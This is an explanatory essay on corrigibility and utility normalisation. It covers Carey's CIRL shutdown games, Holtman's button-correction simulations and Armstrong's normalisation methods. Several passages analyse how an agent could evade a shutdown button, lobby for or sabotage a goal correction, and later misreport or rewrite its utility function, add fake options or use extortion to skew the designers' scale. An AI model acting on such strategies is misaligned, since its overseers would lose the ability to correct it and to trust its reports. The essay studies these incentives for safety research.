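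Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, studied payments for shutting down in a series of small games. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), an AI system is uncertain what a human values and learns from the human's behaviour. In Carey's games, the system has a 90% chance of having the right formula for the human's reward and a 10% chance of having one with a sign error. A risky path is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe path is worth 1. The faulty system values the risky path at 2 or 54, so it always takes it. The human therefore has a 5% chance of losing 50, which makes their expected reward negative whatever instructions they give.

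Adding a shutdown button to the risky path doesn't help if the faulty system can ignore it. The human does better if the designers hard-code the system to obey, because the human can then recommend the safe path and order a shutdown if the system takes the risky one. The human gets 1 when the system has the right formula and 0 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty system can find a way around the button, it will, and the human again expects a loss.

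Carey considers two ways of rewarding the system for staying within reach of the button. One is a large fixed reward for shutting down. But a system with the right formula would also shut down to get this reward, so the human gets nothing in either case. A reward large enough to make a system with the faulty formula shut down when it expects 54 is more than enough for a system with the right formula, which expects 2. The necessary size also depends on the unit. If the designers had written the faulty formula in numbers ten times as large, the system would expect 540, and the reward would have to be larger too.

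The other form of compensation is a deliberately naive version of indifference. If the system shuts down at the button, it receives the utility it would have expected from carrying on. This makes it indifferent once it reaches the button, but it decides earlier whether to go there. If avoiding the button would slightly lower its expected utility, the system goes to it and the human can again get 0.9. The system stays away if doing so brings even a trivial gain, perhaps because it can reuse the button's parts, and the human then expects a loss. The unit of the shutdown goal doesn't affect this choice, because the gain comes from the system's current goal and any positive amount is enough.

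Holtman's agent was just as sensitive. It neither pressed nor disabled the button when doing so would reduce car production in that step by 1%, but it always did one or the other when that would raise production by 1%. Holtman proposes building the button so that tampering with it uses substantial resources.

Carey considers changing the compensation instead, so that the system expects as much utility from shutting down as from avoiding shutdown altogether. It is then exactly indifferent, so its preferences no longer determine what it does. The human could break ties, but ties would arise whenever the system could shut down or change the probability of shutdown. The system would defer to the human so often that there would be little point in giving it any autonomy. Carey leaves the problem unresolved.

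Calculating the payment even one step too early can give the agent an incentive to lobby. Holtman simulated a simplified version of a correction from Soares and colleagues, which starts its forecasts in the step before the press. If the agent spent that step lobbying, it also built nine petrol cars. These were worth 18 under the old reward function and −18 under the new one, so the correction gave the agent an unearned bonus of 36. Because the agent discounted later rewards, the bonus was worth more to it if it came sooner, and at high levels of lobbying power it lobbied for an earlier press. If the new function is multiplied by a, the bonus becomes 18 + 18a.

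### A correction that the agent can sabotage

Holtman's own correction adds the value that an agent with only the old reward function would expect, and subtracts the value that an agent with only the new one would expect. Both forecasts start at the moment of the button press.

While trying to prove that this works, Holtman found that the proof also had to assume that the rest of the world responds in the same way whichever reward function the agent contains. But the agent could make this assumption false, and it had an incentive to do so. Holtman calls the result virtual self-sabotage.

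The real agent contains one composite reward function, made up of the old function, the new one and the correction. The correction subtracts a forecast made for an imaginary agent that contains only the new function. The real agent can therefore build a device that inspects its reward function and wrecks electric-car production if it finds only the new function. The device never goes off, but it lowers the forecast for the imaginary agent, so the correction subtracts less. In the simulations, the agent interrupted car production to build the device, and lobbied for an earlier press to collect the gain sooner.

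The gain depends on the unit of the new goal. Suppose the agent expects to earn 90 on w after the press, and the device would reduce the imaginary agent's forecast to 30. The correction then subtracts 30 instead of 90, leaving the agent a surplus of 60. If the new goal is aw, the surplus is 60a. If the agent has to give up 20 units of v to build the device, it will do so when a is greater than 1/3.

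One solution is to make such a device impractical by shielding the agent's computer and surrounding it with noise generators, so that nothing outside can detect which reward function it contains. The agent could then gain only a tiny amount from a detector, less than it would lose by building one, though a larger unit for w would increase that gain. Holtman was not satisfied with this, because an agent with a mistaken theory of physics might believe that a detector would work, and that belief would be enough to give it an incentive to build one.

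The better repair changes the imaginary agents. Each now contains the same composite function as the real agent, although one pursues only the old goal and the other only the new one. A detector would find the same function in all of them, so it could not single out the imaginary agent. Holtman proved that an agent with this correction acts on the old goal before the button press and on the new one afterwards. The proof doesn't need the extra assumption about the world, but it still requires that the agent can keep its reward function intact.

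Rescaling either goal has no effect on the repaired correction or on the exact compensation formula. The unit of the new goal does matter for a term Holtman added so that the agent would look after the equipment it needs for that goal. Without this term, the agent would not give up even one petrol car to save its ability to build electric cars later. The term imposes a penalty of 10,000 whenever the value the agent could achieve on the new goal falls below 5. If the designers divided w by 100, the agent could never reach 5, because ten electric cars per step would earn it 0.1 per step, which adds up to at most 1 at the discount rate in the simulations. The penalty would then apply whatever the agent did, so the agent would again have no reason to protect its equipment.

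## How can two utility functions be put on one scale?

In Holtman's car factory, one penalty depended on whether the agent could reach a value of 5 on the new goal, and dividing that goal by 100 put 5 out of reach. Designers can avoid this problem by deriving the unit from the utility function itself. For instance, they can divide a utility function w by a measure of how much the agent's choices can change it. Rewriting the goal as 100w then multiplies the divisor by 100 too, so the normalised goal stays the same.

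Normalisation is most useful for an agent that maximises a weighted sum of utility functions, perhaps because it is uncertain which one is right. Armstrong studied this case with the philosophers Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, and described the results in 2018 in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*. The essay begins with somebody who is 99% confident in average utilitarianism, which values a population by its average welfare, and 1% confident in total utilitarianism, which values it by the sum. They can create one person with a welfare of 2, or a thousand people with a welfare of 1 each. Creating one person scores 2 on both theories. Creating a thousand scores 1 on the average theory and 1,000 on the total theory. The weighted sums are 2 and 10.99, so they would create the thousand people despite being 99% confident in the theory that favours creating one.

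Armstrong then adds a theory that multiplies average welfare by 2 to the power of the population. On this theory, creating ten thousand people with a welfare of 0.000001 each scores more than 10^3004. That option wins even if the person's confidence in the theory is only 1 in 10^100.

### Choosing the option set

A normalisation measures how much a utility function varies over a set of options, so the designers must first choose that set. Armstrong uses the agent's deterministic policies. Each policy specifies an action for every situation the agent might meet, and has an expected utility under v and under w.

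The designers could use outcomes instead of policies, but the results can be very different. Suppose the agent can buy a lottery ticket that has a one-in-a-million chance of adding 1,000,000 to w. The best and worst outcomes differ by 1,000,000, but buying the ticket and not buying it differ by only 1 in expectation. If the designers scale w so that its best and worst options differ by 1, w will count for a million times as much when the options are policies as when they are outcomes. A list of outcomes might also include some that no policy could bring about. Adding an impossible outcome worth a billion on w would reduce w's influence on every real decision.

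Most of the methods also need a probability for each policy, because they use an average. The simplest choice is to make all policies equally probable, though Armstrong also mentions basing the probabilities on complexity. Armstrong points out in the 2019 essay *Best utility normalisation method to date?* that even acting at random is hard to define. An agent that types random characters will produce "A" more often than "B′", so the probability of an option could depend on the length of its name.

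The designers must also decide how often to set the scale. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord distinguish narrow methods from broad ones. A narrow method sets the scale separately for each decision, using only the options available at the time. A broad method sets it once, using all the decisions the agent might face, weighted by their probability before the agent learned anything about the world.

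Narrow methods are easier to apply, but they can produce circular choices. When there are only two options, a narrow method makes the gap between them equally large on every utility function, so if the functions have equal weight, the agent picks the option that more of them rank higher. Suppose three functions rank the options A, B, C, then B, C, A, and then C, A, B. Given two options at a time, the agent will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, because two of the three functions support each choice. Narrow methods also hide differences in stakes, because a choice that changes v by 1 counts for as much as a choice that changes it by 1,000.

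A broad scale can become unsuitable as the agent learns more. A commenter on *Best utility normalisation method to date?* gave the example of normalising total utilitarianism before knowing how many lives the universe can support. Suppose the agent's choices are equally likely to change w by up to 1 or by up to 1,000, so the designers divide w by the average, 500.5. If the agent then learns that the true figure is 1,000, w will have about twice its earlier influence, or about a five-hundredth of it if the figure is 1. Armstrong considered normalising separately for each possible size of the universe, but then each life would count for less in a larger universe.

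### Five measures of spread

Let u(π) be the expected utility of policy π, q(π) its probability, and μ the mean of u over all the policies. Each method divides u by a different measure of its spread:

| Method | Divisor |
|---|---|
| Min-max | max u − min u |
| Mean-max | max u − μ |
| Min-mean | μ − min u |
| Mean difference | the sum of q(π)q(π′) × \|u(π) − u(π′)\| over all pairs of policies |
| Variance | the square root of the sum of q(π) × (u(π) − μ)² over all policies |

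Adding a constant to u leaves all five divisors unchanged. It also changes every policy's total by the same amount, so the zero point has no effect on the agent's choice. If all policies are equally good on some utility function, its divisor is zero, but the designers can leave that function out because the agent's choice of policy makes no difference to it.

Min-max normalisation rescales each utility function so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. Economists also call this the zero-one rule, and adding up utilities on this scale gives relative utilitarianism. According to *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024), Dhillon and Mertens derived relative utilitarianism from axioms in 1999. Armstrong finds it odd that the worst policy should affect the scale, since the agent is trying to reach the best one.

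Armstrong finds mean-max normalisation the most appealing, because an agent's job is to move the world from what a random policy would achieve to what the best policy would achieve. The divisor is the difference in utility between these two policies. It is also the most utility an agent would give up to learn its own utility function, since without that knowledge it could only choose at random. Armstrong sees no useful meaning in min-mean normalisation, which compares a random policy with the worst one.

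Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord trace min-mean to the economist Amartya Sen and mean-max to the philosopher Andrew Sepielli. Each offered his rule as an objection to min-max, to show that it was only one of several rules that seemed equally fair.

The two remaining methods use the whole distribution of utilities. The mean-difference method divides each utility function by the average gap in utility between two policies drawn at random. The variance method divides by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to policies whose utilities are far from the mean. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord favour the variance method because they think it gives equally credible theories equal influence.

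One objection to min-max normalisation is that it ignores every score between the highest and lowest. Suppose 100 policies are equally probable. On v, half of them score 10 and half score 0. On w, one scores 10, one scores 0, and the other 98 score between 4.9 and 5.1. Min-max divides both functions by 10, so w has almost no influence on the choice between most pairs of policies. Variance normalisation divides each function by its standard deviation, which is 5 for v and about 0.7 for w, so it gives w about seven times as much weight relative to v as min-max does.

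### Four policies under five methods

The methods can disagree even in a very small example. Suppose an agent gives v and w equal weight and has four equally probable policies:

| Policy | v | w |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 0 | 10 |
| D | 0 | 0 |

Without normalisation, A totals 11 and B and C total 10 each, so the agent chooses A. If the designers write the new goal as 100w, A totals 110 and B and C total 1,000, so the agent chooses B or C. Normalisation prevents this reversal, but the agent's choice now depends on the method:

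| Method | Divisor for v | Divisor for w | Total for A | Total for B or C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 10 | 10 | 1.10 | 1.00 | A |
| Mean-max | 7.5 | 4.75 | 1.54 | 2.11 | B or C |
| Min-mean | 2.5 | 5.25 | 4.19 | 1.90 | A |
| Mean difference | 3.75 | 4.88 | 2.87 | 2.05 | A |
| Variance | 4.33 | 4.76 | 2.52 | 2.10 | A |

Each method in effect sets an exchange rate, which is how many units of v one unit of w is worth. The rate is the divisor for v divided by the divisor for w. It is 0.48 for min-mean, 0.77 for mean difference, 0.91 for variance, 1 for min-max and 1.58 for mean-max. Choosing A instead of B gains 10 on v and loses 9 on w, so the agent chooses B or C if the rate is above 10/9, or about 1.11.

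B and C are equally good under both utility functions, so the agent loses nothing of value when C is deleted. But deleting C lowers the mean of w and raises the mean of v, which reduces the mean-max exchange rate from 1.58 to 1.05. The agent then chooses A.

### What should make no difference

Armstrong compared the methods by asking which changes to a problem ought to leave the normalisation alone. The answers were:

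| Method | Reflection | Cloning | Weak irrelevance | Strong irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mean-max | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Min-mean | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mean difference | Yes | No | No | No |
| Variance | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Reflection means that a utility function v and its opposite, −v, have the same divisor, so that they cancel out when an agent gives them equal weight. In the four-policy example, mean-max divides v by 7.5 but −v by only 2.5, so −v counts for three times as much and the agent tries to make v as low as possible. Min-mean has the opposite bias. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reject both methods because they see no reason to treat a theory and its opposite unequally.

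A method has the cloning property if adding or removing duplicate policies doesn't change its result. Mean-max lacks this property, since deleting C changed the exchange rate. Min-max has it, because a duplicate can't change the highest or lowest utility. A duplicate can, however, change any quantity that involves an average. The designers could avoid the problem by dividing one policy's probability among its duplicates. If A and D have a probability of 1/3 each and B and C have 1/6 each, mean-max gives the same exchange rate as without C. But the designers would then have to recognise every duplicate.

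The irrelevance properties concern observations that make no difference to any of the utility functions. Suppose the agent sees a fair coin land before it chooses among the four policies. It now has 16 policies, because it can choose a different one of the four for heads and for tails. A method satisfies weak irrelevance if such extra policies don't change the exchange rate. Here the highest, lowest and mean utilities stay the same. The variance of each function halves, so the ratio between their standard deviations also stays the same. But the mean-difference exchange rate rises from 0.77 to 0.84, so that method fails weak irrelevance.

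Strong irrelevance extends this to cases where the agent also observes something relevant. Suppose the agent has an even chance of facing a choice that affects only v or a choice that affects only w, and that either choice is between a utility of 1 and a utility of 0. All five methods give v and w the same divisor. Now suppose that whenever the agent faces the choice about w, it also sees a star, which is equally likely to be any of 100 shades. This adds many policies that respond differently to different shades. A random policy will choose well for about half the shades, so most policies are close to the mean. The standard deviation of w falls to a tenth of what it was, and variance normalisation gives w ten times as much weight. Mean-difference normalisation gives it about nine times as much.

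Min-max passes this test because the best policy makes the best choice and the worst policy makes the worst choice, whatever the shade, so seeing the star doesn't change the range. The mean doesn't change either, so mean-max and min-mean also pass. Variance and mean difference fail, which Armstrong calls a big worry because designers could never set aside irrelevant facts about the world and concentrate on the relevant ones.

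A commenter on the essay argued that variance has a practical advantage, because an agent can estimate it by sampling some of its policies but may have too many policies to search for the best and worst.

Min-max also has a weakness that doesn't appear in the table. An option that nobody would choose can still change the decision. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, describe a grant-maker who is unsure whether to count the welfare of all species or only that of humans. The applications have these scores:

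| Application | All species | Humans only |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Disease control | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Suppose the grant-maker gives the two views equal weight and uses min-max. Without the migraine research, both columns have a range of 10, and disease control wins with 2.4 against 2 for each of the others. Including the research increases the range of the all-species column to 70, and cash transfers then win with 1.14 against 1.11 for disease control.

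One remedy is to measure the spread only over the Pareto frontier, the options that the agent cannot improve on for one utility function without doing worse on another. *Quantifying Inefficiency* proposes a rule of this kind and notes that the economist Kenneth Arrow saw the problem with min-max in 1951. In the four-policy example, this rule excludes D, so the lowest value of w becomes 1, and A and B come out equal.

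Even with this remedy, a method's choice can still depend on options the agent passes over. Armstrong notes that this is true of any way of combining utility functions that always selects from the Pareto frontier and doesn't just follow one function.

### Scales tied to something shared

Designers could instead choose something that affects both utility functions and give it the same value in each. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, suggested in a comment on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that an extra dollar should have the same value under every theory. Min-max depends on the best and worst things an agent could conceivably do, while most of its real decisions involve small changes in how it uses its resources.

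Fixing the value of a dollar at 1 causes trouble when money hardly matters on one of the theories. If a dollar is worth 0.001 on w, the rescaling multiplies the value of everything else on w by 1,000. Christiano suggested replacing the dollar with a small share of everything the agent owns, which would be likely to include something of value on each theory.

Armstrong replied that the value of an extra dollar is a local property, so two utility functions that are almost identical overall could still have very different weights. Christiano answered that extra dollars usually have diminishing value, which limits how much a utility function's local behavior can differ from its overall behavior.

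Christiano then found a more serious problem. Suppose an agent has $100 to divide between two goals, and the value of each goal is the logarithm of the amount spent on it. The agent gives the goals weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and starts by spending $50 on each. An extra dollar is then worth the same on both, so the agent follows its weights and moves to a split of $60 and $40. An extra dollar is now worth more on the goal that receives $40, and rescaling the goals to make it worth the same on both again reduces that goal's weight. The next splits are about $69 and $31, then $77 and $23, and eventually the less favoured goal gets almost nothing. Christiano concluded that the proposal might still be sensible for an AI learning what somebody values, but not for moral uncertainty.

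The spiral comes from remeasuring the value of a dollar after each change in spending, so a fixed reference level would prevent it. *Quantifying Inefficiency* describes how Fleurbaey and Zuber scale people's utilities so that, at the poverty line, a little extra income has the same value for everybody.

The choice of anchor can change the answer by several orders of magnitude. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to two hypotheses. On one, a human life and a chicken's life have equal value, and on the other, a human life is worth a million times as much. If the designers fix the value of a human life at 1, a chicken's life is worth 1 on the first hypothesis and 0.000001 on the second. The average is about 0.5, so a human life is worth about two chickens' lives. If they fix the value of a chicken's life at 1 instead, a human life is worth about 500,000 chickens' lives on average. Anchoring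 both hypotheses to a sum of money would give another answer.

Brian Tomasik's essay *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, on the website Reducing Suffering, compares this with a well-known paradox. One of two sealed envelopes contains twice as much money as the other. Someone holding either envelope might reason that the other is equally likely to contain twice or half as much. That averages 1.25 times what they have, so they should switch, and then by the same reasoning switch back.

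In Tomasik's version, somebody can spare either one human or two elephants from pain. They think it equally likely that every individual counts the same or that individuals count in proportion to their number of neurons, which gives an elephant a quarter of a human's weight. If helping the human is worth 1, helping the elephants is worth either 2 or 0.5, which averages 1.25. If helping the elephants is worth 1, helping the human is worth either 0.5 or 2, which also averages 1.25. So whichever option is not used as the unit has the higher average.

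The paradox disappears if the uncertainty is only about facts. Suppose happiness is the amount of activity in certain brain regions, and researchers have measured that activity in humans but not in elephants. If the human's happiness is 1 and the two elephants' combined happiness is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2, helping the elephants has the higher expected value, 1.25 compared with 1. There is only one utility function, so changing its unit multiplies both figures by the same amount. With two utility functions, multiplying just one of them by 1,000 doesn't change the preferences it expresses, but it can change which option has the higher expected value. If the function that counts neurons is multiplied by 1,000, the expected values become 500.5 for helping the human and 251 for helping the elephants.

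Human welfare is arguably a good unit for such comparisons. People know from their own experience how bad suffering is, so they may be uncertain only about how much of the same thing an elephant or a chicken experiences, which would make the question one of fact. But this argument covers only disagreements about how much of one valued thing there is, so it wouldn't help compare a v that counts donations to charity with a w that counts cars.

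Armstrong looked for something that different utility functions might share in *Normalising utility as willingness to pay*, an essay from 2019. Most of the divisors turn out to be prices that an agent would pay, in its own utility, to replace one situation with another:

- **Min-max:** to take control of its decisions from a nemesis with the opposite goal.
- **Mean-max:** to take control from a process that picks policies at random.
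- **Min-mean:** to have the random process in control instead of the nemesis.
- **Mean difference:** to get the better of two randomly drawn policies instead of the worse, on average.

Variance has no such interpretation because it depends on the squares of utilities. A commenter asked what it means to pay in utility, and another answered that the agent accepts a loss somewhere outside the game, but that loss is still measured on the agent's own scale. In the four-policy example, an agent that maximised v would give up 10 units of v to take control from its nemesis, and an agent that maximised w would give up 10 units of w. Treating these losses as equal is the designers' decision, because nothing is exchanged that could be priced on both scales.

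*Best utility normalisation method to date?* keeps the idea behind mean-max but replaces the random policy with a random dictator. The dictator is one of the utility functions, drawn with a probability equal to its weight, and the agent follows whichever policy is best for it. The divisor for u is then

u(best policy for u) − u(random dictator).

In the four-policy example, the random dictator chooses A half the time and B or C the other half, so it averages 5 on v and 5.5 on w. The divisors are 5 for v and 4.5 for w, and A, B and C each total 2.22. The favourites of two equally weighted functions always tie. But a compromise worth 6 on both v and w would total 2.53, and the agent would choose it.

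Disastrous policies don't affect this method, because no dictator would choose them, and duplicates don't affect it either. If u's divisor is zero, every dictator's choice already maximizes u. Armstrong would then have the agent use the other functions to choose among the best policies for u.

The method also tends to count weights twice. If v has a weight of 0.9 and w has 0.1, the random dictator usually does what is best for v. This makes the divisor for v small, so v gains influence from its divisor as well as its weight. In a choice between their favourite policies, v then has 81 times as much influence as w, although its weight is only nine times as large. Armstrong was not sure how serious this was, and found problems with the obvious corrections.

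### Scales set by a bargain

Bargaining theory, like the random dictator method, uses the other utility functions to set the scale of each one. It treats v and w as if they belonged to two people who have to agree on a policy, and starts from a default point, which is what each would get if they failed to agree.

The best-known solution, proposed by the mathematician John Nash, maximises the product of the two gains over the default. If v has weight p, the version for unequal weights that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use maximises

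(v − default v)^p × (w − default w)^(1−p).

Multiplying w by 100 multiplies this product by the same factor for every policy, so the agent's choice doesn't change. The Nash solution therefore doesn't need a common unit, but it does need a default.

Suppose the default in the four-policy example is D, which gives 0 on both functions, and the agent can choose a lottery between policies. If it chooses A with probability t and B otherwise, it expects 10t on v and 10 − 9t on w. With equal weights, the product of the gains over the default is highest when t is 5/9, which gives about 5.56 on v and 5 on w. If the default is instead the worst value of each function on the Pareto frontier, the default for w is 1 rather than 0, and the product is highest when t is 1/2.

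The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution rescales each party's utility so that the default is 0 and the best outcome that party could get is 1. The solution is the point on the frontier where both parties get the same fraction of their possible gain. With D as the default, each party gets about 53% of its possible gain when the agent chooses A with probability 0.53.

Armstrong's mutual worth solution, from *Gains from trade*, uses the same two reference points but maximises the sum of the scaled utilities. Setting the best outcome at 1 means measuring how much each party would value control over the other's decisions. With D as the default, A totals 1.1 and B totals 1, so the agent chooses A. If the default value of w were 5 instead, w could rise by only 5, so each unit of w would count twice as much as a unit of v and the agent would choose B or C.

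| Solution | What it requires | What the agent does if the default is D |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | A default for each party | Chooses A with probability 5/9, otherwise B |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | A default and a best result for each party | Chooses A with probability 0.53, otherwise B |
| Mutual worth | A default for each party, and what it would gain from controlling the other's decisions | Chooses A |

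Armstrong designed the mutual worth solution to reflect differences in power. His example is a trade between a galactic republic and a slug that may own one leaf. The republic can gain only a leaf, so its utility is divided by a tiny number and its preferences dominate the sum. The slug can gain a galaxy's resources, so its preferences count for very little. Under min-max normalization, both sets of preferences would have equal weight, and a large part of the galaxy would go to growing leaves.

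Maximising a sum can leave one party worse off than the default. If the policy with the highest total gives one party a gain of 1/2 and the other a loss of 1/4, the mutual worth solution selects that policy. Armstrong accepts this because a party that doesn't know whom it will meet can expect to gain more from such deals than it loses.

A commenter on *Gains from trade* found a more troubling case. Suppose Alice has 51 units of a resource, Carol has 49, and each values every extra unit equally. Alice could gain at most 49 units and Carol could gain 51, so each unit counts for slightly more on Alice's scale, and the solution gives Alice all 100. Carol would have received everything if she had started with slightly more than Alice.

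The Nash solution removes the need for a common unit, but it has a different weakness. Its result can depend on how the designers divide the agent's life into decisions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate this with two decisions in which v and w favour opposite options. The options differ by 19 on v and 1 on w in the first decision, and by 1 on v and 19 on w in the second. If the agent bargains over each decision separately, it tosses a fair coin both times and expects 0 on both functions. If it bargains over the two together, it can follow v on the first decision and w on the second, which gives 9 on both functions. An agent that normalises v and w once and maximises their sum gets 9 on both either way.

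The default is also harder to identify when both goals belong to a single agent. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that bargaining between moral theories is only a metaphor, so there may be no fact about what would happen if the theories failed to agree. They suggest three candidates for the default: the worst available value for each theory, the random dictator (where a theory picked at random decides), and something outside the bargain, such as doing nothing.

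For an agent whose goal may change, a natural default is what it would do if it kept v. In the four-policy example, that is A. Any other policy would lower v, so the Nash solution would also be A. If the default were instead what the agent would do after changing to w, the solution would be B or C. In either case, the choice of default would determine the outcome of the bargain.

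## What incentives does each normalisation create?

A normalisation sets the scale of a utility function using facts about what the agent could do, and the agent can often change those facts. Suppose an agent acts on v but knows that its designers will later have it maximise an equal mixture of v and w, each divided by a measure of its spread. If the agent judges those later choices by v, it has a motive to make w count for less before the designers set the scale. Exact compensation would remove this motive, because a compensated agent plans as if it were going to keep v. The motive remains if the designers rely on normalisation alone or if the compensation is inexact.

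We can see how the agent might profit by adding two policies to the earlier four:

| Policy | v | w |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 |
| B and C (identical) | 0 | 10 |
| D | 0 | 0 |
| E, a compromise | 6 | 8 |
| F, a disaster for w | 0 | −10 |

### Disasters that nobody would choose

Under min-max normalisation with only A to D available, both divisors are 10, and A wins with a score of 1.10, while B and C each score 1.00. Nobody would choose D, but deleting it reduces w's range to 9, and A then ties with B and C at 1.11. If a coin toss decides between A and B, the agent's expected v falls from 10 to 5, so it would give up as much as 5 units of v to keep D available.

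Adding F doubles w's range to 20, so each unit of w counts for half as much. This can change the result when the compromise, E, is available. With A to E, E wins with 1.4 against 1.1 for A. With F added, A wins with 1.05 against 1.00 for E. The agent gains 4 units of v by making a disaster for w possible, although it never intends to cause it. Any disaster worse than −7.5 on w would be enough to make A win.

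The agent also has a reason to eliminate disasters for v. If a policy worth −10 on v and 0 on w were added to options A to D, v's range would be 20. B would then win with a score of 1.0 to A's 0.6, and the agent would lose all 10 units of v.

*Intertheoretic utility comparison* points out that although the normalised functions change smoothly with the data, a tiny change in them can abruptly change the best policy. For example, when D is missing and A ties with B, adding an option worth 0 on v and 0.99 on w makes A win.

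The agent may be able to distort the scale without building anything, because impossible outcomes can distort it too. A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* worried that somebody could include such outcomes on purpose. An agent acting on v could do this by convincing its designers that F was possible.

Acquiring power can have a similar effect. Suppose w is proportional to the resources the agent controls, while v has steeply diminishing returns. If the agent went from one person's share of the world's resources to all of them, w's range would grow by a factor of about 8 billion, but v's might only double. In later decisions about modest amounts of resources, w would then have almost no influence.

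### Extortion

Armstrong objects in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that counting the worst policy seems to expose a utility function to extortion. In the compromise, for example, suppose somebody who cares about w learns that an extortioner is about to give the agent the means to carry out F. Without F the agent will choose E, worth 8 on w, and with F it will choose A, worth 1. The victim would give up as much as 7 units of w to keep F out of the option set. The extortioner doesn't have to threaten to use F, because making it available is enough to change the agent's choice.

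Bargaining solutions have a related weakness, because the agent may be able to change the default. With D as the default, the Nash solution gave A a probability of 5/9 and B the rest. Suppose an agent acting on v can arrange for F to happen if there is no agreement. If t is the probability of A, the product of the gains over the default becomes 10t × (20 − 9t). This is highest when t is 1, so the threat makes A certain and raises v from about 5.56 to 10.

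*Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* sets extortion aside by considering a single agent that is uncertain about its own utility function, so that its only opponent is itself. This is reasonable if the agent gives both v and w their weight from the start. But an agent that acts on v first can treat its later self as an opponent while w has no influence over what it does.

### Duplicate policies

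Under the four methods that use averages, the agent can change the scale by creating new ways to do the same thing. For example, it could install a second button for A. The table shows how many units of v one unit of w is worth when the options are B, C, D and one or more copies of A. The agent chooses B or C if this figure is above 1.11.

| Method | One copy of A | Two copies | Three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
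| Min-max | 1.00, chooses A | 1.00, chooses A | 1.00, chooses A |
| Mean-max | 1.58, chooses B or C | 1.07, chooses A | 0.81, chooses A |
| Min-mean | 0.48, chooses A | 0.91, chooses A | 1.30, chooses B or C |
| Mean difference | 0.77, chooses A | 1.03, chooses A | 1.17, chooses B or C |
| Variance | 0.91, chooses A | 1.07, chooses A | 1.14, chooses B or C |

Under mean-max, adding one more button, a copy of A, gains the agent 10 units of v. The copy brings v's mean closer to its maximum, which reduces v's divisor and makes v count for more. Adding nine copies of D, the option of doing nothing, would also change the choice to A.

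Under min-mean, mean difference and variance, two extra buttons would make the agent lose 10 units of v, so it would have a reason to remove them. Copies of A increase the gap between v's mean and its minimum. They also increase v's variance and mean difference at first, because they make high and low scores on v closer to equally common.

*Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* suggests that sensitivity to duplicates is easier to accept if the policies have weights, which the designers could divide among copies. But the agent could make each copy slightly different, perhaps by changing its value on w by 0.001. The designers would then need a rule for when two policies are similar enough to share a weight, and the agent could design its copies to evade that rule.

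### Misreporting

An agent that can't change its options may still be able to misreport v. Suppose the designers use min-max and the options are A to E. An honest report leads to the compromise, E. If the agent reports E as worth 0 on v instead of 6, E's total falls from 1.4 to 0.8 and A wins with 1.1.

Somebody speaking for w could respond by reporting A and E as worth 0 on w. A and B would then tie at 1.0. A coin toss between them averages 5 on v and 5.5 on w, so both sides do worse than with the compromise.

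Reading v directly from the agent's program may not prevent this, because the agent could first rewrite v so that E really was worth 0. The rewriting would be worthwhile according to the original v, because it would lead the designers' method to choose A.

The best misreport depends on what the agent knows about w. Suppose it knows nothing, and assumes that a policy's chance of winning rises in proportion to its reported score. Let r(π) be the score it reports for policy π, and μ the mean of v. Its expected gain from the report is then proportional to

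the sum of r(π) × (v(π) − μ) over all policies.

Min-max normalisation keeps scores between 0 and 1, so the agent does best by giving 1 to every policy that is above average on v and 0 to the rest. It should therefore exaggerate E's score and report it as equal to A's, which raises the sum from 8.48 to 9.6.

Variance normalisation penalises this exaggeration. Moving E's score to the extreme increases the variance of the report, so the method divides all the scores by a larger number. The sum is now 20.6 for an honest report and 19.6 for the extreme one. When the variance is fixed, scores proportional to v(π) − μ give the highest sum, so the agent does best by reporting honestly.

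*Intertheoretic utility comparison* credits Cotton-Barratt with showing that variance normalisation resists strategic distortion in some circumstances, when whoever reports one utility function doesn't know the others. But an agent whose designers have told it about w does know the other function. Under variance normalisation, an honest report again leads to E, with 3.28 against 2.66 for A. If the agent instead reports E as worth 0 on v, A wins with 2.73, so the agent gains by lying.

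The protection also depends on shared beliefs about how probable the outcomes are. Suppose the designers calculate the variance as if all five policies were equally probable, but both sides think that only A and E can win. Each side then wants the gap between A and E to account for as much of the variance as possible, so it places the other three policies exactly halfway between them. The report for v gives 1 to A, 0 to E and 0.5 to the rest, and the report for w gives 0 to A, 1 to E and 0.5 to the rest. All five policies tie, including D, which is worthless on both functions.

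Resistance to lying is only one test of a method, because designers ultimately care about the quality of the choices. When everybody exaggerates under min-max, the result resembles approval voting, in which voters mark each candidate as acceptable or unacceptable. Approval voting is a respectable way to make group decisions, so min-max might do better in practice even though it encourages exaggeration.

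The random dictator method is unaffected by disasters only if the agent nominates the best policy for each function. Suppose another policy is worth 9.9 on v and −10 on w, and the agent nominates it for v instead of A. The random dictator's average on w falls from 5.5 to 0, so w's divisor rises from 4.5 to 10. A then beats the compromise by 2.08 to 1.99, whereas the compromise would have won if the agent had nominated A.

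According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, any method that always selects from the Pareto frontier and doesn't just follow one utility function will sometimes reward a lie. *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* accepts this as unavoidable in bargaining.

### Wants that the agent cannot satisfy

A utility function can lose influence because it includes a strong preference about something nobody can change. Suppose v and w both give ordinary outcomes values from 0 to 10, but w adds 90 if the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd. Under min-max normalisation over outcomes, w's range is 100, so differences between ordinary outcomes count a tenth as much in w as in v. Somebody who cared about w could get more of everything else they wanted by giving up the preference about the stars.

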